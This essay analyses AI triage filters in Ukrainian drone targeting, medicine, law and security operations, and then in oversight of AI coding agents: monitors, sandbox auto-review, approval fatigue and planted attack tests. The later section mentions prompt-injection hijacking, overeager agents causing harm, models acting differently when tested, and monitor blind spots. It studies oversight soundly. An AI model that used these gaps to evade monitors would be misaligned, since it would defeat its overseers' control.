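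The same threshold would be reckless in a city. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Analysis of the wreckage showed that the drone had used AI to choose its own target, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026). Nobody reviewed the choice, and it is unclear whether the software mistook the petrol station for something else or its makers wanted it to attack such places.

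Jamming pushes both armies towards that kind of weapon because it can cut the link between a drone and its crew, leaving the operator with no video to check. One answer is a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable, which has no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that these made up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard was using by September 2026, up from about a fifth. The pilot still sees the video and makes the decision. The other answer is to put the detector on the drone. LB.ua describes a model in use with a Ukrainian brigade that can pick out a target and follow it to impact with or without a pilot, even under jamming. Andreasen wrote that systems that search for, select and attack targets entirely by themselves remained uncommon.

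### The OCHI archive and the labels it needs

After the fighting, the video can also be used to train AI models. OCHI, a non-profit Ukrainian system, collects feeds from more than 15,000 drone crews. Its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, told Reuters in December 2024 that it had gathered two million hours of footage since 2022, as RNZ (2024) reported. Watching it all once would take about a thousand people a full working year. The archive was growing by about six terabytes a day, according to DroneXL (2024). Dmitriev called the footage "food for the AI" and expected models to use it to learn combat tactics and how to spot targets.

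As with Maven, people have to label the video before it can train a detector. According to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Over 50,000 video streams monthly* (2025), a team of specialists labels new footage every day for the ministry's own collection. By March 2026 that collection held "millions" of labelled frames from tens of thousands of flights, according to the ministry's *Ukraine is the first country in the world*. At 30 frames a second, two million hours contain about 216 billion frames, so even ten million labelled frames would be only about one in 20,000. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so this wastes less footage than the ratio suggests.

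Camouflage is harder to deal with. If a labeller misses a howitzer under a net, the frame goes into training as empty ground, and the software learns to ignore that kind of net. Labellers can correct this when a gun fires or drives away, by going back to earlier footage in the archive and marking where it was hidden. That takes much longer than labelling a tank on a road, and the ministry has not said how often its team does it.

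### Sharing the data with firms and allies

Ukraine began opening this material to others in 2026, after talks the year before:

- In March the government let Ukrainian companies and allies train models on battlefield data. Developers send their code to a secure platform and cannot copy the footage, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*.
- In June an American company, Enabled Intelligence, offered half a million hours of Ukrainian drone video for training, as reported in RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine gives allies thousands of hours of battlefield footage* (2026).
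- On 24 August Britain signed an agreement to become the first foreign partner with access to the Avengers database, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*.
- On 24 November Germany signed a letter of intent to become the first country to receive Delta itself, without any Ukrainian operational data, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Takes Its Battlefield-Tested DELTA System Global*.

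Ritters (2026) writes in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* that the March portal gives "direct access" to more than two million hours of footage. That conflicts with the ministry's account of the platform. The number also matches OCHI's total from more than a year earlier, so it may be out of date.

The allies have good reason to want real footage. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting program was correct about 25 percent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 percent confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. Ukrainian data might not prevent such errors elsewhere, as Maven's drop in performance between Afghanistan and the Philippines suggests. The first British trial uses Ukrainian data and buried fibre-optic cables to detect people approaching a military base, including protesters. Most people who approach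 a position near the front are soldiers, which isn't true outside a British base, so the developers will have to reset their threshold using British data.

### Many reviewers, one map

Dividing the review among units leaves more time for each decision. June's hits averaged about 6,700 a day. A cell of 20 people working around the clock would have had a little over four minutes for each. If the 15,000 crews in OCHI's network had shared those hits evenly, each crew would have made about 13 in the whole month. The work arrives unevenly and crews have many other duties, but they would still have more time for each hit than the cell would.

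Local reviewers also know things that a distant cell does not. They may know which farmhouse still has people in it, or that a neighbouring unit moved its vehicles last night. Andreasen makes the best case for local review, though he is arguing for the US Army to buy Delta and offers no error rates. His main example is an exercise in Germany where a platoon-sized Ukrainian group stopped an American armoured brigade. This is evidence of the group's speed, but little evidence of how often it identified targets correctly.

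Once somebody marks a shape on the shared map as an enemy vehicle, every unit nearby sees that label, even if it is wrong. A second crew that flies over to check already knows what it is supposed to find, as did the watchers who followed the white Corolla in Kabul. If the crew agrees, the record shows two sources, but the second adds little evidence. Two crews may also report the same vehicle separately, so that it appears on the map twice. If 1 percent of the 8 million objects that troops add each month were wrong, the map would gain 80,000 errors a month, and each would stay there until someone noticed it. Andreasen lists stale tracks, duplicate reports and compromised accounts among the failures that units should train for.

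Errors on a shared record are easy to correct if the person who knows better can see the layer and has the authority to change it. A wrong marker in Delta is therefore probably less dangerous than a wrong entry in the American target database.

Delta seems to leave more of the judgment about each flagged object with people than a small central cell could, but it does much less for objects that the software never flags. Although the reviewers are spread along the whole front, they all rely on the same Avengers software. If it has not learned to recognise a new kind of camouflage net, every command post is likely to miss the guns underneath, and adding reviewers will not help unless some of them watch video without waiting for an alert.

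### Points for filmed hits

Ukraine rewards drone units for confirmed hits through its Army of Drones.Bonus scheme, or ePoints. Troops enter each hit in Delta, and a fund under the Ministry of Digital Transformation verifies it, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Ukrainian defenders have neutralized over 260,000 enemy UAVs*. The footage gives Ukraine a record that the US military apparently lacks for its AI-assisted strikes. In principle, officials could compare Avengers' detections with the verified results to work out how often an alert led to a real target.

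But a reward affects which events crews record. A crew has good reason to upload clear film of a burning vehicle, and much less reason to report that it hit a decoy or lost its drone in the trees. It may also prefer targets that will look good on film, or hit a wreck that another crew has already disabled. Verification can reject false claims, but it can't recover failures that nobody reported. Even for reported strikes, film of an explosion proves that the drone hit something but may not show what it hit.

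Recorded hits nearly doubled between January and June 2026, but the increase is hard to interpret. More drones and better crews would raise the count, but so would longer summer days, more units joining the scheme, or more diligent filing. The ministry attributes the rise to more targets being hit, which very likely explains some of it.

The scheme is not known to award points for recognising a dummy tank or for deciding that a grey shape is a tractor. Those judgments are the least likely to be recorded, although a detector that struggles with decoys would learn more from them than from another video of a burning tank.

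## How filters take over judgment from reviewers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intelligence unit collects 100,000 items a day, such as video clips or squares of satellite imagery. A hundred of them matter, and the unit has enough people to review 2,000. Software scores every item and passes on the 2,000 with the highest scores, which include 80 of the hundred. Reviewers who recognise 95 percent of the important items they see will find 76. Even perfect reviewers would find only 80, because the other 20 are among the 98,000 items that nobody opens.

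The calculation is general:

items found = items that matter × filter's recall × reviewers' recall

Better training or screens for reviewers can add at most four finds a day. Raising the filter's recall from 80 to 90 percent would add nine or ten with the same reviewers.

When review capacity is fixed, the filter determines which errors people can correct. Reviewers make the final decision on each of the 2,000 items and can reject any false alarms, but they have no say about the 20. An official can truthfully promise that a human checks every target even though nobody has looked for those 20.

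The filter is still useful. If the unit picked its 2,000 items at random, about two would matter, and the filter shows reviewers forty times as many.

### Why the misses stay unknown

The unit knows it found 76 important items but doesn't know there were 100. Opening a random sample of the discarded items would usually miss the important ones among them. If an analyst opens 500 of the 98,000 discarded items, 20 of which are important, the expected number of important items in the sample is 500 × 20 / 98,000, or about 0.1, so the analyst will find none on nine days out of ten.

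That result is weak evidence. If n random checks turn up no cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n at 95 percent confidence, a rule of thumb called the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug companies use this rule to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial had. Here the limit is 3/500 of 98,000, or about 590 items. The filter may have missed nothing or as many as 590 items, in which case it passed on only 12 percent of what mattered.

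Lawyers have the same problem when software sorts the documents for a lawsuit and nobody reads the low-scoring ones. They check a sample of the discarded documents, which they call an elusion test. In a worked example in ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, reviewers check 383 of 100,000 discarded documents and find five relevant ones, so between 400 and 3,000 relevant documents could remain. The sample size of 383 comes from conventional settings for confidence and margin of error. For the intelligence unit, a sample of that size would usually contain nothing relevant, leaving an upper limit of about 770 on the number of relevant items missed.

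A very low rate of relevant documents among those discarded can also amount to a large number. The law firm Sidley describes a dispute in an Illinois federal court in which a sample of almost 2,400 discarded documents contained two relevant ones, or 0.08 percent. The court-appointed special master pointed out that this rate implied about 530 relevant documents among the 660,000 discarded. Because the sample contained only two relevant documents, the real number could be anywhere from about 70 to 2,000.

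An agency can get a better estimate by pooling its samples. At 500 checks a day, the unit would open 15,000 discarded items in a month and find about three that mattered. It could then estimate that the filter was missing between 4 and 57 such items a day. After a year it could narrow this range to between 14 and 27. But by then the engineers would probably have changed the filter and the enemy would probably have changed its camouflage, so the estimate would describe conditions that no longer held.

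### Training on what people have reviewed

The missing labels also affect the next version of the software. Engineers like to train on items that reviewers have already labelled, because this requires no extra labelling. In the example, that gives them 2,000 labelled items a day but none of the 20 misses. Suppose the 20 are launchers under a new kind of net. The new version gets no examples of the net, so nothing in its training would raise the score of such items. If the engineers treat every unopened item as empty, they also add 20 wrong labels a day.

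Testing a filter only on reviewed items overstates its recall. A new version that finds 79 of the 80 important items in that set appears to have 99 percent recall, but its recall over the whole collection is 79 percent.

Medical researchers call this verification bias, and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites a description of it from 1983. Doctors give the definitive test only to patients who already look ill, so a study of those patients can give a wrong estimate of how well a diagnostic method works on everyone else. In machine learning the usual term is selective labels. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which a model accepts only cases with one particular feature, and all of those cases turn out well. Repeatedly retraining the model on the accepted cases reveals nothing about the rest.

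The filter's output can also determine where people search next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2017) studies software that sends police to the areas with the most recorded crime. Officers then record more crime in those areas because they spend more time there. In the paper's mathematical model, this can keep sending police back to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate. Including crimes reported by residents reduces this effect but does not remove it.

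Drone flights could create the same feedback loop. Suppose two valleys contain equally many hidden weapons depots, but nine of every ten flights go to the northern valley because the first depot was found there. The northern valley will then produce about nine of every ten finds. A planner who assigns flights according to finds will maintain the imbalance indefinitely. Dividing finds by flights would show that the valleys are alike. Ensign and colleagues' remedy likewise changes the software's input data rather than the software itself. Such corrections cannot help with a valley that no drone has visited.

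### Five choices that come before the review

The example has a single cut-off, but real systems contain several choices that shape what a reviewer sees, and different people make them:

| Choice | Who usually makes it | What the reviewer can see of it |
|---|---|---|
| Categories: what the software looks for | The office that orders the software and writes the list of labels | The labels, but not what the list leaves out |
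| Threshold: the score an item needs | An engineer, a supervisor or the customer | Sometimes the number, rarely the items below it |
| Ranking: which items come first | The engineer who defined the score, or the officer who typed the request | The order, but often not the reasons for it |
| Summary: what a condensed report keeps | Whoever trained and instructed the language model | The finished text and any links to sources |
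| Default: what happens if nobody objects | The commanders who write the procedures | The rule, if someone has explained it |

A gap in the categories is the hardest of these to notice. In *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested software that screens photographs of the eye for three diseases. They examined 12 photographs that the software had discarded although doctors had marked a disease. Three showed damage associated with severe short-sightedness, which was not one of the three diseases. The form had no box for other abnormalities, so the doctors had probably ticked the nearest disease. The software correctly ruled out that disease, but it still removed three photographs of damaged eyes from the queue.

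In some fields, it is clear who sets a filter's threshold. In legal software, the case's owners usually choose it, according to Reveal's *Evaluate Classifier*, and everything below it counts as not relevant. Officers reportedly chose the threshold for Lavender, but for most military filters it is not publicly known who chose it.

When reviewers run out of time, a ranked list acts as a hidden cutoff. An analyst who reaches item 2,000 at the end of a shift never opens item 2,001, even if the software flagged it. An enemy can exploit this without fooling any reviewer. If 500 dummies score near the top of the list, they push 500 other items out of the day's review, even though nobody has changed the software or its settings.

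Reviewers who see only a summary lose details within items as well as whole items. A default matters most when reviewers have no time to think, because it then becomes the decision. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 that involved the Patriot, an American air-defence missile, and killed three people. Failures in its automated tracking and its system for recognising friendly aircraft contributed, as did an established practice of leaving the Patriot on its automated settings.

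Such accidents are not all the fault of gullible operators. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) note that if procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers responsible for those procedures. Unless someone opens the items a filter discards, everyone proceeds as if they contained nothing useful.

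### Experiments with right and wrong advice

Officials often cite human review as a safeguard, but researchers have seldom tested it. The 2026 survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* calls human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated" part of responsible AI in its field. The only directly relevant evidence it found was a very small test in which expert reviewers accepted deceptive cyber threat reports as often as authentic ones.

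Automation bias can lead a person to act on wrong advice from a machine (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission).

Horowitz and Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries respond to advice when identifying aircraft. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They learned three identifying features and practised five times with feedback. They then made ten identifications of partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After most answers, they received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came at random from an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing, and was randomly right or wrong.

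People changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent among those who knew the least about AI, 25 percent among those in the middle and 16 percent among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right, so these rates measure how readily people take advice, not how often it misleads them.

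Kahn and colleagues separated good changes from bad ones. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked at the easier rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant:

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Rejected correct advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

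These are shares of all the contradictions, whether the AI was right or wrong, so they understate both errors. After adjusting for differences between the groups, an estimated 18.2 percent of the public and 8.3 percent of cadets followed the AI's advice when it was wrong.

The cadets' result is encouraging, and a reminder that people can also trust a machine too little. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

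Officers in a war may not do as well as the cadets did. The cadets took a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, and each had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. By contrast, the artillery officer who clicked "accept, accept, accept" in Maven was working through items that the software had already marked. The experiment also could not test for errors of omission, the kind a filter is most likely to cause.

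Radiologists have made far more errors of commission. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced readers, and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced.

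Kahn and colleagues also cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. Improving a filter might therefore make its reviewers less careful. In the capacity example, the improvement would usually still be worthwhile. If the filter's recall rose to 90 percent, the reviewers' recall would have to fall from 95 to about 84 percent to cancel the gain.

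### When the software flags nothing

The best evidence on omission comes from breast screening. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examine 60 cases without AI, and again six weeks later with a commercial program that marked suspicious areas. They chose the cases so that the program was wrong in nearly half. On the 14 cancers the program missed, the readers' median recall (called sensitivity in medicine) fell from 71 percent without the program to 39 percent with it.

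The readers saw the same images both times, so the cancers were no harder to find in the second round. They looked around slightly less, at 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47. That difference seems too small to explain the fall, so they may have looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them. False prompts did much less harm. The readers cleared 39 percent of the healthy cases that the program had wrongly marked, against 21 percent without AI. Cases with more prompts took longer, with a median of 34 seconds for four or more prompts and 25 seconds for none, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

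The study had only ten readers and 14 missed cancers, and every reader did the unaided round first. Still, the drop is large enough to matter if extra staff are expected to catch a filter's misses. If the same rates held in the capacity example, reviewers with time to open all 98,000 discarded items would find about 14 of the 20 misses without knowing the scores, but only about 8 if they knew the filter had discarded those items.

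Other software directs where commanders look. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, January 2026) reports an experiment in which 25 military students in a simulated command post protected a convoy with the help of drones. An eye tracker followed their gaze. If they missed an important change for three seconds, such as the loss of a drone, a message appeared or part of the display changed colour or blinked. Their scores improved, although 88 percent did not notice the cues.

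A follow-up in June by Jei, Armstrong and Sasangohar (2026), *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR*, compared visual cues alone with visual cues plus sound. Each of the 35 participants, most of them cadets, tried both. With sound, they noticed 64.3 percent of major events before any prompt, against 45.8 percent without it. They also scored about 8.8 points higher out of 100, but they did not act faster. The tool issued prompts about equally often in both conditions, and it also prompted people who had noticed an event but not acted on it.

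The improvement in noticing is fairly convincing. The gain in score may not hold up, because it was barely statistically significant and a selection procedure had chosen the model's terms from many candidates. The study had no session without cues, none of the participants was a mission commander, and the eye tracker mainly covered one of several displays.

Designers had also decided beforehand which events deserved a cue. The June experiment included no important event outside that list, so it cannot show whether guided commanders overlook events without a cue, as the mammogram readers did. People who do not notice a cue also cannot question whether it is drawing their attention away from something else.

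How software marks an object may also matter. In *Effects of Clutter and Cueing Methods in AI-supported Visual Search*, Boursier (2026) had 20 people look for targets in aerial scenes with either boxes around the software's detections or a blur over everything else. The two methods worked equally well in simple scenes, but in cluttered ones people with the blur were faster and found the task less tiring. The blur could still be a poor choice for a military analyst, because it would also cover whatever the detector had missed.

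### People also filter

Defenders of filters can fairly reply that unaided people miss things too, as the prison television tests showed. A screener who looks away from a feed leaves no record of what he missed. An engineer can measure a filter's recall by running the same recordings through it again and counting what it misses, which nobody can do with a tired night shift.

Experts can be inconsistent. In a study by Park and colleagues, three retina specialists independently graded 6,904 photographs. For age-related macular degeneration, one found 99 percent of the cases on which the other two agreed, another found 94 percent, and the third found 65 percent. Some of that gap reflects disagreement about what counts as early disease, but a patient's diagnosis would still have depended heavily on which specialist graded the photograph.

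Park and colleagues then simulated a filter that discards photographs with low scores and sends the doctors only the rest. For diabetic eye disease, the doctors would have read 7 to 8 percent of the photographs, and average sensitivity would have fallen from 91.7 to 88.4 percent. A clinic that could read only 8 percent and chose them at random would find about 7 percent of the cases. This is the same coverage argument made for Maven, but supported by measurements.

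The measurements were possible only because three doctors had read every photograph, including those the filter would have discarded. They also revealed a problem. The developers had set the threshold to catch 99 percent of cases in earlier data, but on these photographs the filter passed on only about 96 percent of the diabetic cases that the doctors had caught. The study left out photographs on which the comparison doctors disagreed, so the result in an ordinary clinic could be worse. (VUNO, the company that makes the software, took part in the study.)

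A filter can be better than unaided review, provided that someone tests it where people will use it and keeps testing it. But human inconsistency has one advantage, which is that doctors who miss different patients can catch one another's mistakes. Clinics that use the same software and threshold lose this check, because they will all discard the same kinds of photograph.

### What the remedies cost

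Showing the age and source of data is easy, because the system often holds both already. Kahn and colleagues found that cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser was extensively tested. They interpret this as well-calibrated trust, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. The cadets would presumably have trusted a false label just as much, so somebody has to keep such labels accurate. If most items carry a warning, people will dismiss it, as commanders reportedly did before the strike on Minab.

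Training also takes little time. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) found that intelligence analysts were initially about as good as the general public at telling AI-generated images from real photographs. After a short course, they improved and wrongly rejected fewer real photographs. Another quick measure is to make reviewers record their own answer before they see the software's. At ten extra seconds per item, this would take the unit in the example five and a half hours of staff time a day. Both measures improve judgment only about items that people see.

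Sampling the discards takes more reviewer time. If the unit uses 500 of its 2,000 daily reviews for these checks, it gives up reviewing the 500 lowest-scoring items on its list. If those contain 5 of the 80 important ones, the unit loses about five finds a day. That is a large loss for an estimate as loose as 4 to 57 misses after a month. The unit can learn more from the same effort by choosing which items to check. *Hidden Tails* (2026) shows how to rank possible checks by how much uncertainty about risk each removes for the effort it takes. The unit would probably check many items just below the threshold and a few from across the rest of the discards, since a new kind of target might score near zero.

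Legal software offers a variant that samples the whole collection, including reviewed items, to estimate recall directly. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing* says this takes roughly the same effort near the end of a review, because people have already labelled most of the high-ranking documents in the sample. It would be no more precise for the intelligence unit, since a sample of 500 from all 100,000 items would contain only 0.5 important items on average.

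Lowering the threshold can help with some targets and not with others. When Park and colleagues lowered it for diabetic eye disease, they recovered about two of the three percentage points of lost sensitivity, and the share of photographs doctors had to read rose by only about one percentage point. For macular degeneration, that share rose from 14–17 percent to 18–22 percent with little gain in sensitivity. Lowering the threshold for a random share of items also gives engineers labels for items below the usual threshold, so the next version of the filter can be trained on some of the misses.

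A second filter helps most when it misses different important items from the first. Suppose the unit gives two filters 1,000 places each, and each filter lists 70 of the hundred important items. If their misses are unrelated, reviewers will see about 91 of those items. If both filters miss the same 30 and differ only in their false alarms, reviewers will see 70, ten fewer than the 80 they would see with the original filter alone. Two programs trained on the same labelled video may well miss mostly the same items, so the second filter should use a different sensor or source.

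Disagreements between checkers also take time to settle. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes a trial in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists who normally read each case. With half as many independent human readings, the screening found as many cancers, but 38 percent more cases went to arbitration. In another evaluation, total human readings fell by 41 percent and arbitration rose by 11 percent.

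Slower approval takes more reviewer time than the other remedies, and it mostly prevents wrong approvals rather than missed items. If each review takes twice as long, the same staff can review only 1,000 items. If 70 of those are important, even perfect reviewers would find six fewer important items than before. But hurried reviewers who wrongly approved 1 percent of the 1,920 unimportant items among the original 2,000 would make about 19 bad approvals a day. Careful reviewers who wrongly approved 0.2 percent of the 930 unimportant items on the shorter list would make about two. When an approval leads to an air strike, preventing 17 wrong ones justifies missing six targets. A unit that has to warn of incoming missiles might reasonably choose the faster review.

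## What military triage shows about reviewing AI outputs in bulk

AI systems now write code, answer questions and work as agents that run commands and change files on their own. They produce far more than anyone can read, so companies handle the output much as an intelligence unit handles its video. Software scans everything and selects a small part for people to check.

### How much of the output people see

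Programmers at Meta review one another's code before it goes into use. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that in one year the number of code changes per developer rose by 51 percent and the average change doubled in length. AI agents accounted for more than 80 percent of the increase in the number of changes. The share of changes reviewed within a day fell. Meta responded with RADAR, a system that scores the risk of each change and releases low-risk ones without a human reviewer if they also pass other automatic checks. It has screened 535,290 changes and released 331,720.

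Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk score flags 10 percent of changes and catches 60 percent of those that would cause an incident. The other 40 percent of harmful changes would be among the 90 percent left unflagged.

The changes that RADAR handled caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. This is only weak evidence that RADAR reviews code better than people do, because RADAR selects the safest changes to handle. With the score in the example, unflagged changes would cause incidents at about one-thirteenth the rate of flagged ones even if nobody reviewed either group.

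OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it can do limited damage. A second AI model approves or denies any request to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The second model reviewed the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask a person.

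OpenAI also runs a monitor over its internal coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor covers more than 99.9 percent of the traffic, but people see only the interactions that appear problematic.

The parts of these systems correspond closely to those of military triage:

| Military triage | Review of AI output |
|---|---|
| Sensor feed | Log of what the AI system wrote or did |
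| Detector | Monitoring model that scores or judges each item |
| Analyst | Human reviewer |
| Approval of a target | Release of code, or permission to run a command |
| Unreviewed remainder | Everything that no person reads |

When a monitor checks for dangerous commands, though, a false alarm usually wastes time, while a miss lets the damage happen, so reviewing AI output is more like watching for an enemy attack than like choosing targets.

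### Approval that turns into habit

Many coding agents ask the user's permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of these requests. A careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were safe, so that figure does not prove carelessness.

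Anthropic tested 1,053 paid participants by replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. Anthropic's classifier, a program that judges each command, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). About 17 percent of people refused the command when it came early in a session, but only about 5 percent did when it came after 50 or more requests.

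People also added little to what the classifier caught. They refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands it missed, although they would have refused about 16 if their refusals had been independent of the classifier's. Using both checks would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0 percent with the classifier alone to 89.6 percent.

Anthropic was about to make the classifier its default, so it had an interest in the result. The participants were not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad approval. The announcement omits how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in this test. The decline over a session fits the artillery officer's experience with Maven. But each participant saw only one planted command, so those who saw it late in the session may have been clicking through requests quickly from the start.

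Users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, compared with 3 percent of its requests to run a command. They may pay more attention to a few large decisions than to hundreds of small ones. But people also reject plans because they want something different, so the 39 percent doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

### Missed errors and missing context

A company may deliberately accept more misses. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe OpenAI's automatic code reviewer, which was checking more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside the company in October 2025. They gave up some recall for higher precision because programmers ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms. The operators in Somalia had disconnected Maven for much the same reason. The value of showing a programmer a possible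 bug is, in their formula,

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose that checking a comment takes 15 minutes and that a wrong one wastes another 30. If the bug would waste ten hours, the comment is worth showing when it has at least a 7 percent chance of being right. If the bug would waste one hour, the chance has to be at least 50 percent. A single threshold for all bugs would therefore hide some serious warnings or show too many trivial ones.

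OpenAI measured the reviewer's recall only on bugs that people had already found, so the measurement leaves out bugs that nobody noticed. Testing a military filter only on reviewed items has the same weakness.

A monitor may also lack information that exists elsewhere, as the planners of the Minab strike did. For example, a command that uploads code is routine if the destination is private but may be a leak if it is public. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Anthropic's classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository was public. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent.

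An automatic check can also go wrong by relying on old records. RADAR classifies some AI tools as trusted partly because their changes caused no incidents in the previous 60 days. If engineers replaced the model behind such a tool yesterday, most of that record would describe the old model.

### What logs and planted tests make possible

Analysts can rerun a better detector on old drone video, but the camera may never have recorded a launcher hidden under a net. An agent's log can include every command and its result, so a company with complete logs can rerun a better monitor on last month's sessions and find what the old one missed. But the monitor has to receive those logs. Codex's second model, for example, reviews requests to leave the sandbox and may never receive a record of what the agent does inside it.

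Complete logs also contain employees' conversations. OpenAI argues that showing reviewers only suspicious sessions limits how much of these conversations they read. Sampling the other sessions to look for misses would therefore take time and reduce employees' privacy somewhat.

Planted tests are much easier to run for software than for drones. Anthropic changed only the text of a request, so approving it did no harm. With 1,053 trials, it could estimate the participants' recall to within about two percentage points, a far more precise estimate than the intelligence unit in the earlier example could get from a month of random sampling.

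But a planted test measures recall only for the kinds of error someone thought to plant. OpenAI's second model denied 99.3 percent of artificial cases in which hostile text had hijacked the agent, but only 90.3 percent of those in which an overeager agent was about to cause harm on its own. Deception can also make test results misleading, either because an enemy hides or because a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

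Many software errors can be undone, unlike an air strike. Meta can reverse a faulty change, and people have some time to reject an AI-written change after RADAR approves it. But some software errors are permanent, such as publishing a company's secret code. It makes sense to save human review for changes that could cause permanent errors, and Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to working systems themselves. Someone who sees five such requests a day is more likely to read them than someone who sees 200 requests of every kind.

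### Alert screening in computer security

Security operations centres have features of both settings. Their analysts watch an organisation's computers for attacks and decide which software alerts to investigate. They work with digital logs, as reviewers of AI output do, but they face human opponents who try to stay hidden.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) surveys 87 core studies of software that filters, ranks, groups or explains alerts. It cites measurements from one centre where only about 0.01 percent of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. Overloaded analysts cope by silencing whole types of alert, skimming by severity and relying too much on the software's severity scores. An attacker who sets off only minor alerts can exploit all three habits.

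One filter cut false alarms in a company's logs by 53 percent. Another, DeepCASE, cut the workload by about 90 percent by grouping similar sequences of events so that an analyst can judge a whole group at once. Even that may not be enough. If a centre receives 100,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01 percent, or ten, are real, a 90 percent cut still leaves 10,000 alerts. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 100 analysts a full shift.

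It is hard to know how well these results would hold elsewhere. Researchers evaluated only a small share of the systems in working centres. One filter caught 99.6 percent of highly critical alerts, but at a single organisation and with data that outsiders cannot examine. Ban, who led that study, also co-wrote the survey, but colleagues without a conflict of interest graded the study's evidence. Of the 11 representative studies on linking alerts into one attack, nine used recordings from the same DARPA programme. Many filters also learn from analysts' past decisions, so if a tired analyst closed a real attack as harmless, the filter learns to do the same.

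A related problem is how analysts should use the confidence score beside an alert. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, assumed that missing an attack costs ten times as much as investigating a false alarm. An analyst should then investigate any alert whose chance of being an attack is at least

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss) = 1 / (1 + 10) ≈ 9 percent.

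This works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 30 percent of the alerts scored at 30 percent really are attacks. Chowdhury and Tanvir compared three rules on a public set of network records, using a simple statistical model called logistic regression and a random forest:

| Rule for investigating an alert | Logistic regression: missed attacks | False alarms | Random forest: missed attacks | False alarms |
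|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 50 percent | 23,693 | 12,959 | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Uncalibrated score of at least 70 percent | 32,490 | 9,285 | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| Calibrated score of at least 9 percent | 2,286 | 20,396 | 77 | 18,007 |

They conclude that misleading confidence displays cause more missed attacks and that displays aligned with costs prevent them, but no analysts took part in the study. It represented each display by a fixed threshold, so it shows the effect of moving a threshold, not how people react to a display. The 70 percent rule also added only 109 misses with the random forest. An extra safeguard for uncertain alerts, those scored between 45 and 55 percent, had no effect because the 9 percent rule already covered them.

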